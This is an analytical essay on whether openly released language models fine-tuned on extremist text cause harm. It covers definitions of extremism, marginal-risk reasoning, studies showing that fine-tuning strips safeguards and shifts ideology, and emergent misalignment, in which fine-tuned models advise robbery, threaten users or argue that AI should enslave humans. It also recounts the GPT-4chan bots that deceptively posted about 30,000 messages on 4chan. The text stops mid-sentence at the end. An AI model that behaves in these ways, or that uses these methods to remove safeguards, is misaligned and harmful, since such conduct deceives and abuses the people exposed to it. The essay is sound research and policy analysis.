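# Whether openly available language models trained on extremist writing cause real-world harm

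## Background to the question

An extremist-trained language model is a text-generating program deliberately trained on hateful or extremist writing. If its maker posts it online, anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it in private. The best-known case is GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber trained in 2022 on posts from an anonymous message board notorious for racist abuse. People disagree about the effects of such releases. Some think they only add to the large amount of offensive text already online. Others expect them to make propaganda cheaper, draw new recruits to violent movements and produce fake public opinion in bulk. Reading a model's output can't settle the disagreement, because these are claims about cause and effect.

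### How a model becomes public

A language model learns patterns from a large amount of text and then writes new text in response to what a user types. It stores these patterns in its weights, the many numbers that set how strongly the model's internal parts affect one another. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with a long stage called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous general collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

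Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it is far cheaper than building a model from scratch. The same review gives a figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Someone who wants a model with an extremist voice can therefore fine-tune one that somebody else paid to build. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) sampled a general collection of training text in *Beyond the pale* and found that it also contained some extremist writing, but nobody puts such writing in general collections to give a model an outlook.

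A model is also only one part of the product most people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and other components. Such a system can include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. OpenAI runs all of this on its own computers, so it can read the logs and close accounts.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has released for public download. ("Open source" normally implies that the training data or code is public as well.) *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by releasing the weights. The developer can't undo the release, though it can always open a closed model later. It also can't see who uses the model or trace abuse back to a source. Anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and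 many people without that skill can then use the altered copy. The framework, written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, gives equal space to the benefits of openness, such as letting outside researchers inspect the model and letting users keep sensitive data on their own premises or adapt the model to a neglected language.

Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take a lot of computing power to run and alter, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. That is somewhat reassuring where the danger depends on having the best model available, but less so for abuse and slogans, which a small model can write. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards, though the number of models doesn't show what their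 users did.

### What counts as extremist

Scholars and governments have never agreed on a definition of extremism. Nikolaev and Mattheis compare three.

Under the UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*, a person is extremist who promotes an ideology that rests on violence, hatred or intolerance and seeks to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn liberal parliamentary democracy, or to deliberately create conditions in which others can do either. The accompanying guidance narrows this considerably. It limits intolerance to active repression, which goes beyond strong dislike. Holding a belief is never enough on its own, and the definition excludes lawful expression, including campaigning for Parliament to change the law. A later government, from the other main party, kept the wording and promised in its March 2026 action plan, *Protecting What Matters*, to embed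 the definition across departments.

In *Extremism*, Berger (2018) defines an outlook as extremist if it holds that one's own group can never survive or succeed without hostile action against a group of outsiders (the "out-group"). Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks and discrimination to genocide. Governments can also be extremist, and Berger counts the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the United States, as extremist.

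Schmid (2013), in *Radicalisation, De-Radicalisation and Counter-Radicalisation*, lists traits instead. Extremists tend to be antidemocratic, intolerant and uncompromising, to think that the end justifies the means, and to prefer force to persuasion and uniformity to diversity. Schmid says an extremist programme contains "many" of these traits but doesn't give a number. He also treats extremism as relative to a benchmark, which in Western societies means values such as pluralism and the rule of law.

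A pamphlet might urge voters to elect a parliament that will deport every follower of one religion, by statute and without violence. Berger's definition counts this as extremist, and he gives a nearly identical example. The UK guidance is harder to apply. The pamphlet's aim plainly negates other people's rights, but the guidance exempts campaigns to change the law, and the exemption probably takes precedence as long as the campaign stays lawful. The pamphlet meets Schmid's criteria of intolerance and uniformity but not those of violence or contempt for elections, so whether it is extremist by his list depends on how many criteria the reader requires.

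The definitions diverge in the same way on real text. Nikolaev and Mattheis had several language models sort web documents by each definition. One of them, Google's Gemma 4, flagged 301 documents under Berger's wording and 195 under the UK's, including 153 flagged under both. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read ten documents per definition. Of the UK ten, five were extremist and none was plain hate speech. Of the Berger ten, two were extremist and four were plain hate speech. The sample is tiny, but the difference is what one would expect from the wordings.

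In that coding, hate speech meant a text that expresses clear hatred of an out-group but carries no familiar extremist narrative, so it needs no political programme. Speech can be offensive without expressing hatred. Mocking a religion's doctrines may offend every believer who hears it, but British policy does not target it. The definition of anti-Muslim hostility in *Protecting What Matters* protects people rather than beliefs, and it covers stereotyping only where the speaker intends to encourage hatred. For example, a joke about scripture is offensive, a post that calls all the faithful vermin is hateful, and a tract that presents their expulsion as necessary for the nation's survival is extremist by Berger's test. Plenty of writing falls between these categories. One of the thirty documents that Mattheis read was meant to make extreme ideas look normal, and writers often design such texts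 to stay within a platform's rules.

### Four kinds of system

Arguments about "extremist AI" routinely mix systems that have little in common.

Extremist-trained models, as defined at the start, reflect the outlook of the hateful or extremist text used to fine-tune them. They differ from general open-weight models whose safeguards somebody has removed so that they no longer refuse requests. A model of this second kind may never have been fine-tuned on propaganda, and its output may be bland unless a user asks for something harmful. It is dangerous because it will comply with such requests.

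Fringe chatbots are hosted services that their operators have configured to favour an extremist or hateful outlook. If the model's weights aren't public, the operator can watch the conversations and switch the service off, though it may not want to. Mainstream chatbots are widely used assistants and companions, such as ChatGPT, that their companies can monitor and restrict. Users sometimes get round the restrictions with cleverly worded requests (jailbreaking), but the company can see the attempt and patch the gap.

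Evidence about one kind doesn't automatically apply to another. Nikolaev and Mattheis blur this distinction somewhat. To show why extremist text in training data is an urgent problem, they cite news reports of violence by chatbot users, a test in which mainstream chatbots helped with planning attacks, and research on extremists who jailbreak chatbots. This evidence is worrying, but they don't trace any of it back to extremist text in the training data, and none of it involves a model that someone trained to be extremist.

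### From model to victim

A published model can hurt people only if someone obtains it and uses it for a harmful purpose. The later steps depend on the kind of harm. In one route, the output reaches an audience, changes what they believe, and leads someone to behave differently.

| Possible harm | Who has to read the output | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt to targets | The people under attack | Nothing more; reading it is the injury |
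| Normalisation (hateful views come to seem ordinary) | A broad public, repeatedly | Belief about what is acceptable |
| Propaganda | Sympathisers and waverers | Belief, then support for the cause |
| Radicalisation | One person, often the user | Belief and, for violence, behaviour |
| Influence operation (a covert, organised attempt to sway a public) | People who take the source for genuine | Belief or behaviour |
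| Help with violence | The user alone | What the user is able to do |

Each added step in a causal chain makes the harm at the end less likely. If one case in ten survives each of five steps, one in 100,000 reaches the end. Hurt to targets is the easiest harm to cause because it has the shortest chain, though a single insult does far less damage than a killing. Help with violence doesn't require an audience or a change of belief, because the user has already made up their mind. Its effect depends on uplift, the practical help a model gives beyond what ordinary public sources would supply.

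People who argue about this question most often take for granted the step from belief to behaviour. Schmid considers it well established, after decades of research, that radical attitudes need not lead to violence. Definitions of radicalisation also differ. Berger's includes a hardening of views about an out-group even if nobody acts on them, while those of some security agencies Schmid quotes include the acceptance of violence. A claim that a model "radicalises" people could therefore mean that it makes them more hostile or that it makes them dangerous, and evidence of greater hostility is much easier to get.

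### Marginal risk

Extremists had pamphlets, forums and search engines before they had language models, so the useful quantity is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily new defences could cope, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked left the analysis incomplete. They say those studies aren't necessarily wrong, but don't show an added risk on their own.

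The core of the idea fits in one line:

**marginal harm = N × p × h × u**

Here N is the number of users, p the chance that a user uses the model harmfully, h the average harm per harmful use, and u the share of that harm that users would not have done with other tools. If 10,000 people run a model, 2% of them use it to attack others, and each of those users does one unit of harm, the total is 200 units. If they would have done 95% of that harm with other tools anyway, u is 0.05 and the release added 10 units.

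Most disputes about these models concern one of the four terms. People who argue that offensive words are already plentiful are arguing that u is close to zero. That may well be true for insults, but it is less obvious for a program that answers back or writes a thousand variations of a message in an afternoon, since an old forum archive does neither. Kapoor and colleagues contrast two cases from other fields. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little. Image models fine-tuned to make sexual pictures of a specific person added a good deal, even though Photoshop had existed for decades, because they allowed non-experts to make such pictures.

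The formula has weaknesses. Because h is an average, it hides rare disasters, and one massacre can outweigh a great many insults. The terms are also correlated, since people who look for an extremist-trained model are probably more likely than most to misuse it. The value of u depends on the comparison. It may be large relative to a world without language models, but tiny if dozens of similar models are already available to download. N is very hard to know once copies circulate.

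### Three grades of evidence

Harmful output is the easiest evidence to collect. A researcher can prompt a model to write something vile, which shows that the model can do it but not whether anyone else would use it that way or be influenced by the result. In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) also focus largely on what is possible. They map "affordances", meaning the opportunities that AI gives extremists, and caution that different groups won't take up every opportunity equally.

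Effects on people are harder to measure and are a later link in the chain. In one experiment that Baele and Brace cite, a fabricated video of a politician making a joke that insulted Jesus had negative effects on the participants who watched it. An experiment with a comparison group can show that the material caused the change. But because the researchers show participants the material, the experiment can't show that it would have reached anyone otherwise, and an attitude reported on a questionnaire may fade within days.

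A documented incident can show that AI was misused outside the laboratory, but a single case can't show how often such misuse happens or what the culprit would have done without the tool. Its effects may also be unknown. Before a 2024 Democratic primary, for instance, a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote, but the recording doesn't show how many people stayed at home. Collections of incidents may also include cases that caused no harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines incident reporting to include misuse that was only potentially harmful, and it warns that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. The Biden recording was also cloned audio, so it is no evidence about a text model trained on extremist writing.

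## What training on extremist writing changes in a model

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one word fragment). At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, the software draws one word according to those probabilities, and the process starts again with the longer text. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities. The training program takes a passage from the chosen texts and checks, word by word, how much probability the model gave to the word the author really wrote next. The penalty for each word, or loss, is:

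**loss = −log p(next word, given the words before it)**

The loss is 4.6 if the model gave the right word a 1% chance, and 1.6 if it gave it a 20% chance. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Over many passages, the collection's typical phrases become more likely, and other phrases become less likely because probabilities must sum to one.

Small changes in the probability of each word compound over a sentence. If fine-tuning doubles the chance of each word in a twenty-word slogan, the chance of the whole slogan, which is the product of the twenty, rises by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. A fairly light round of training can therefore make a model routinely produce a sentence that a general model would almost never write.

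Training on extremist posts optimizes a model only to predict them, and the model can get better at this in several ways. It can pick up their style, including the slang, tone and layout of a thread. It can become more likely to take an extremist stance, so that it answers an open question about immigration as a member of the forum would. It can also gain knowledge, such as what a code word means or which attackers a movement admires. A model can show one of these effects without the others. For example, it might imitate a forum's sneering tone without arguing for anything, or argue for mass expulsion in the prose of a think tank. The difference matters because different harms depend on different effects. Abuse aimed at a target needs little more than style, propaganda needs a stance, and practical help with violence needs knowledge.

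### Extremist text in ordinary training data

Fine-tuning on extremist writing rarely adds wholly new material to a model's training. Nikolaev and Mattheis looked for such writing in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion word fragments that the research institute Ai2 compiled to train its OLMo models. Most of Dolma comes from web crawls that other developers also use, so most general models have very probably been trained on the same documents.

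Four language models classified 200,000 randomly drawn documents, and a fifth, GPT-4o mini, rechecked every document they flagged. One of the four, Llama 3, flagged 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but only 1,262 when the prompt asked whether a document met any of the three definitions. This is inconsistent, because the second count should be at least as high as the first. GPT-4o mini also rejected most of the documents Llama 3 flagged. Gemma 4 was more reliable, with between 150 and 217 of its flagged documents passing the recheck, depending on the definition.

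Mattheis read thirty of the remaining documents and judged ten to be extremist and six to be hate speech. Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, and two of those openly called for violence. None was jihadist, perhaps because platforms remove material from banned terrorist organisations more strictly. Most of the other fourteen were news reports about extremism, heated political writing, or texts about foreign disputes that she couldn't classify without more context.

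Roughly 200 documents got through the automated stages, and about half of those that Mattheis read (16 of 30) were extremist or hateful. That leaves about 100 in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about five billion documents apart from computer code, so the same rate gives an estimate of 2.5 million for the whole collection. The rate already accounts for the expert's review, so the estimate shouldn't be reduced for it again. Ten of the sixteen documents were extremist, which gives about 1.6 million for extremist text alone.

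Nikolaev and Mattheis make a weaker claim, that hundreds of thousands of such documents would remain even if they had overcounted tenfold. Only thirty texts were read, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. But they could not check for documents the classifiers missed, so they treat their figure as a lower bound.

One document in 2,000 is only 0.05% of the collection, whereas propaganda can make up 100% of a fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on propaganda mostly changes how much weight the model gives to patterns it already has. Nikolaev and Mattheis examined the training text and not the output of any model trained on it, so their count doesn't measure how a model behaves.

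### From fine-tuning to prompting

In 2019, the terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in California, ran some of the earliest tests of deliberately extremist models. It fine-tuned GPT-2, then among the most capable text generators, on white supremacist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist material. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) report in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that training on the manifestos of white supremacist killers took ten to twelve hours on a modest rented computer, and that the resulting model answered most prompts with convincingly radical text.

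The models learned style and stance together, and the two couldn't be separated. Whatever the prompt, the output kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto, and a model trained on one ideology couldn't easily switch to another.

A year later the centre tested GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service, without training it further. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked it directly about QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret satanic elite, it gave neutral and mostly accurate answers, including that there was no evidence for the supposed insider's credentials. They then put three questions and answers written from a believer's point of view at the top of the prompt and asked the same questions again, and GPT-3 answered as a believer would. The information was already in the model, and three examples were enough to change the stance of its answers. With a sample of a neo-Nazi forum in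 the prompt, GPT-3 also produced new threads with several distinct voices, which the manifesto model could not have done.

McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, so they probably didn't pick rare successes. But they judged the credibility of the text themselves, and they based their warning about large-scale radicalisation on what the model could write, without measuring how the text affected readers.

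### What fine-tuning adds to a prompt

Three examples may be enough to make a general model express extremist beliefs, so whether training one is worth the effort depends on the effect the user wants.

The strongest early argument for training models on extremist writing was that it could teach them the right vocabulary. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, argued in a guide republished in 2023 that off-the-shelf models can't mass-produce convincing extremist prose, because each movement has its own jargon and insiders soon spot a fake. Its solution was fine-tuning, but its fine-tuned models still wrote a lot of junk, and most of the usable passages needed small corrections from someone who knew the jargon.

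Later evidence suggests that someone who has posts from a forum can supply much of that jargon in a prompt, without training a model. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, asked Llama 3.3 to define terms from two forums, one for incels (men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner) and one for white supremacists. With little more than the term, the model defined 44.7% of the incel terms correctly. With full instructions and ten real posts containing the term, it defined 90.3% correctly. With the same help, it defined only 73.5% of the white supremacist terms correctly, probably because that forum's members rely more on acronyms and symbols that context doesn't explain. The study tested understanding, and writing fluently in a jargon may be harder than defining its terms.

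Training can strongly affect a model's style. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, a 2026 study, describes a model meant to write calming replies to toxic comments. After fine-tuning on examples of such replies, 0.8% of the model's replies were toxic. Adding Reddit comments to the training data raised the share to 13.3%, and the model began to mirror Reddit's style. Training on a forum devoted to hatred would presumably have a larger effect, since Reddit is a general discussion site and the model was meant to reduce hostility.

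However, a rise in toxicity after training on extremist posts doesn't prove that the extremism caused it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini became more toxic after training on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. One version threatened to kill a user for voting, which the original model never did. A fair test therefore needs to compare the extremist-trained model with a copy of the same original model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless text.

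Researchers have compared training and prompting more directly for political stance. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) showed that training on as few as 100 partisan questions and answers could shift a model's politics. The shift also spread to other topics. GPT-3.5 moved sharply to the right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models clearly better at distinguishing neighbouring political positions, while explicit ideological prompts added only a little.

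In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers about economics with a consistent political lean. For comparison, they gave the original model five of those answers as examples in its prompt. On economics, the prompt reproduced most of the political shift that fine-tuning caused. On other subjects, such as criminal justice, the fine-tuned model generally shifted much further than the prompted one, and it sometimes endorsed racist pseudoscience absent from its fine-tuning data.

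Graham and colleagues also scored answers to leading questions for extremity, from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning economics raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28 on hard-right questions and from 0.11 to 0.31 on hard-left ones. The rise on both suggests that training partly instilled a right-wing outlook and partly loosened the model's restraint in every direction. The gap between training and prompting was also widest for answers that safety training normally suppresses.

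A prompt may be enough to get slanted text on one subject from a model that doesn't refuse the request. Fine-tuning extends the outlook to subjects nobody mentioned and makes the model less likely to refuse. Its effects stay in the weights, so a person who downloads the model gets the outlook without needing a clever prompt.

When Graham and colleagues repeated the right-leaning economics training on the open-weight model Gemma 3, however, the average shift was about a fifth as large as on GPT-4.1. Their main datasets and Chen's also consisted of tidy answers written by other language models, which look very little like posts in a forum archive.

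### Toxic text in pretraining

Some extremist writing enters a model much earlier, as part of a general collection of text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this does not simply make the finished model worse.

They trained a series of small models, each with about a billion weights, on the same amount of clean web text plus a varying amount from 4chan, the message board behind GPT-4chan. The 4chan share ran from zero to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was a polite instruction in the prompt. Another, steering, finds the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text and pushes the model away from it as it writes. An automatic rating tool scored the output from 0 to 100, and these are the averages on a test about minority groups:

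| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Further training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than its clean counterpart before these treatments but less toxic after any of them. Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has fewer separate directions of internal activity than concepts to represent, so rare concepts share space with unrelated ones. More examples of toxic speech gave toxicity a clearer direction of its own, which the researchers could then suppress with less damage to everything else. The benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Strong steering still made the models noticeably worse at predicting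 ordinary text.

This weakens the argument that extremist documents in a collection like Dolma must make mainstream developers' chatbots extremist, because much depends on the later stages of training. It is less reassuring about models made extremist on purpose, because their makers have no reason to carry out the clean-up. A direction that is easy to subtract may also be easy to add, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

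The rating tool measures toxicity rather than extremism, so a polite essay advocating ethnic expulsion might score quite low. The experiments didn't examine whether the 4chan models took political positions or persuaded anyone. The models were also tiny by current standards.

### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can produce others that the trainer didn't intend. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes including arguments that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

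In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad material. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. They compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern that they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary pretraining text, this pattern is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an unaltered GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

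Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many voices, including nasty ones. Narrow training on bad answers strengthens a voice that would plausibly give such answers, along with that voice's other habits. If that is right, extremist posts should trigger this effect strongly, since the hostile voice is explicit in them and doesn't have to be inferred, as it does from faulty code. A model trained to rant about one minority might then also give reckless medical advice or encourage crime, even if its maker wanted only the rants.

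Emergent misalignment can be reversed or avoided. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in one model with about 120 examples of secure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases stopping the training earlier prevented it, while the model kept over 90% of its performance on the task. Training on bad medical advice was an exception, because the misalignment appeared early and couldn't be separated from learning the task. Extremist text probably resembles the medical case, because the harmful content is itself what the model learns. Both remedies also depend on the trainer wanting to use them.

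Changing the pretraining data doesn't seem to protect a model much against later harmful fine-tuning. The four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) were pretrained on different mixtures of text about how AI systems behave, and the mixtures affected their behavior at first. After narrow harmful fine-tuning, all four became misaligned, with comparably extreme outputs. Removing extremist documents from general pretraining data might likewise offer little protection if someone later fine-tunes the model on such documents, although this experiment varied writing about AI, not extremist writing.

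The percentages also need careful reading. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can differ considerably in which bad behaviours they display. It also warns that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned, which is a real risk when the training data is forum posts, since these are often incoherent.

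The closest evidence on raw human writing goes against the persona theory's prediction. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the patterns behind emergent misalignment. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of political opinion. They then fine-tuned three open-weight models on selections of these documents, each paired with a question it might answer.

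The training changed very little, except that it made the models less coherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a model that was incoherent in 32% of its answers. Results were worse still with the raw documents, and the models often produced text resembling a web page instead of answering the question. But training on new questions and answers that another language model wrote on the same themes raised the rate to as much as 10.8%, while the answers stayed mostly coherent. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing caused the difference.

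A model trained on forum posts may therefore imitate them well but show little harmful behaviour on other tasks. That would fit the Middlebury manifesto model, which could write only manifestos. However, Vetter and colleagues didn't use extremist propaganda, which repeats a single outlook far more consistently than a mixture of fan pages and political blogs does. It is still unclear whether that consistency would be enough to spread the outlook to a model's other behaviour.

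## GPT-4chan and the argument that offensive output does little damage

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, trained GPT-4chan and used it to write tens of thousands of messages to people who didn't know that a program was answering them. He then released the model in June 2022. Kilcher called the project a prank that hurt nobody, and hundreds of AI researchers condemned it. Much of the argument made no progress because people treated posting the messages and publishing the model's weights as one act.

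### How Kilcher made the model

The training text came from /pol/, short for "politically incorrect", 4chan's most active board. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues had published an archive of the board for researchers in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). It contained 134.5 million posts in 3.3 million threads from June 2016 to November 2019. The posts had permanently disappeared from 4chan.

Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on this archive. GPT-J is an open-weight model from the open-source research group EleutherAI, with about six billion weights, which is small by current standards. According to The Next Web, he also built the board's thread structure into the system so that the model could reply like a regular user. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported in The Gradient that the project took roughly three months and that Kilcher originally planned to write a paper on whether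 the board's users could tell the bots from people.

Posting as ykilcher, in *GPT-4chan*, the model's documentation page, Kilcher warned that offensive output was very likely and strongly advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits. He also suggested a use for it in detecting toxic text. The idea is to measure how probable a passage is under the fine-tuned model and under the original:

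**score = log p(text under GPT-4chan) − log p(text under GPT-J)**

A sentence scores 6.9 if GPT-4chan assigns it a thousand times the probability that GPT-J does, and such a sentence probably resembles /pol/ more than ordinary writing. Kilcher called his first results promising but gave no figures for them on the page.

### Thirty thousand posts

The first bot posted under the flag of the Seychelles because Kilcher had disguised its location. After 48 hours many users had decided it was a bot, and he switched it off. Most of them hadn't noticed that nine more bots had also been running for the previous 24 hours. Together the bots wrote about 15,000 posts that day, or roughly one a minute each. This was more than 10% of all posts on the board, which fits The Next Web's figure of around 150,000 posts a day. Kilcher then improved the bots and ran them for another day, bringing the total to over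 30,000 posts in some 7,000 threads. All the bot counts come from his own video.

The large number of posts from one small country attracted attention. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, describes users opening threads to work out who was behind them. Some suspected a government agent or a whole team. Others correctly guessed that it was a bot, but some users rejected this because the account didn't respond like one. Many blank replies finally exposed it. Real users often post a picture without any words, and the model had learned to leave out the words but couldn't attach a picture.

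Users on /pol/ kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher withdrew his own. This suspicion is the clearest recorded effect on the board. The model might not have passed for human elsewhere. Posts on /pol/ are anonymous and often erratic, so a strange reply stands out less there than in most conversations.

### The truthfulness score

Kilcher also reported that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a standard test of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. In his video he said that training on 4chan "definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

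GPT-4chan scored 22.5% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, about the same as blind guessing (22.6%). The other two models scored slightly below guessing because they had absorbed the misconceptions and picked them. In The Gradient, Kurenkov argues that fine-tuning made GPT-4chan forget some of these misconceptions and answer more randomly. If so, training it on random strings would also have raised its score.

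GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its answers out. But the test counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a true remark on another subject passes. An automatic judge marked the answers, and Kurenkov points out that text like this was probably new to it. So the result can't show that the model had more knowledge or was less deceptive. It does suggest a flaw in the test, and Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, counts that as a legitimate contribution to research. Kilcher could have made this contribution by publishing the scores, without posting anything on /pol/ or releasing the weights.

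### Publication and removal

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released his video and put the model's weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Visitors could download the model or try it in the browser. He also published code for running the model on a server, but withheld the code for the bots.

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face staff a few weeks earlier, but the feature that would have let them restrict who could download a model wasn't ready. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that the company also had no content policy for such a case. Its terms of service contained little more than a statement that it could remove anything at its own discretion.

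Three days after the release, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the company's first decision. He called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But the model could stay if its page carried clear warnings and the browser demonstration was off. Delangue thought it was useful for researchers to see what such training does and to compare the model with others. He also noted that other language models already learn from some 4chan text in pretraining.

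Hugging Face held that position for about a day. Users objected that it made no sense to leave the files open while engineers finished the restriction, and the company rushed the feature out on 7 June. Soon afterwards it blocked downloads altogether. By then the model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times, and several people had posted copies elsewhere.

Kilcher asked in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on the model's page, what he could do to get the model restored, and said he would accept warnings or registration. A Hugging Face staff member replied that the company had weighed reproducible research against the spread of racist, sexist and similar content "that directly hurts people". The staff member said it had first tried to agree on changes with Kilcher, but time ran out and the concern about harm prevailed. The company later made the block indefinite because it could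 find no licence or registration scheme that would ensure people used the model only for research.

The company based this reasoning on what the model was likely to do when others used it, not on any reported injury. It put the burden on those who wanted access.

### Kilcher's defence

Kilcher's defence had three premises, and each of them excuses something different.

Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) quotes GPT-4chan's creator, Yannic Kilcher, complaining that he had heard vague statements but "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". If true, this would count in favour of both letting the model post on 4chan and publishing it.

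In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022), GPT-4chan's creator argues that /pol/ was already that toxic, that its users expect both bots and very bad language, and that his posts only made them wonder who was posting from the Seychelles. This argument can only excuse posting on /pol/, since it doesn't apply to what someone with a downloaded copy of the model might post on a school's message board.

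Kilcher also said that other free tools could do the same. He challenged his critics to name a harm from the model's availability that would be impossible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". This argument about marginal risk can excuse only the model's publication. It doesn't excuse the 30,000 messages Kilcher sent, because it makes no difference to the people who read them that he could have used another program.

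### What the critics objected to

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, made the most careful objections in *Decision to Post*, a discussion KCramer opened on the model's page. Her main concern was that anyone could download the model. She saw nothing wrong with building it from 4chan posts and testing it.

She also objected to the posting, because Kilcher had exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to discriminatory messages without their knowledge or consent, which she said no research ethics board would have approved. An ethics board decides before an experiment begins, so this objection holds even if nobody was hurt. Kilcher answered that he is a YouTuber and not an academic. That explains why no board had authority over him, but it made no difference to the people on /pol/. Vee has little sympathy for users who received messages modelled on their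 own posts, but still considers the deception a breach of research ethics, separate from the release.

Oakden-Rayner then used the posting as evidence about the release, arguing that the model's capacity for harm was no longer hypothetical because someone had already produced tens of thousands of abusive comments with it. Kilcher replied that the experiment had nothing to do with hosting the files. He was right that they were separate acts, but the experiment was still evidence about the release. It showed that one person could flood a large forum for a day, but not how many of the people who downloaded the weights could or would do the same.

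She proposed a remedy from medicine, where researchers who want sensitive data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Kurenkov thought Kilcher could have done something similar by asking people to email him for the model, as he did for the logs of the bots' conversations. Kurenkov also lists four earlier projects that trained or used models to generate hate speech to improve its detection, none of which released a model trained to produce it.

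On 21 June Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated an open letter, *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan*, which had 360 signatures by 5 July. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but they condemned Kilcher's decision to post the output deceptively on a board they linked to white supremacist violence. Two of the researchers who had compiled the 4chan archive signed the letter.

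The letter's title and argument concern the model's deployment, although Vee describes it as a censure of the release, so its 360 signatures are not a verdict on open weights. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the letter as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher.

### What the lack of reported harm shows

Several critics thought the demand for a concrete victim was itself unreasonable. Jonathan Mannhart, in a reply collected by The Gradient, compared it to a polluter asking to see the lung cancer his smoke had caused. The comparison is partly sound, because if 100,000 people read a batch of posts and each becomes slightly more hostile, nobody will be able to point to the person who was harmed. But it assumes that the posts do make readers more hostile, as smoke does cause cancer, and that was the point in dispute.

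How much the silence proves depends on how likely anyone was to notice. Suppose somebody starts out thinking it equally likely that the bots did or didn't do some particular harm. If the harm had occurred, the chance of anyone noticing it and tracing it to the model might have been 5%. The chance of harm, given that nobody has reported any, is then:

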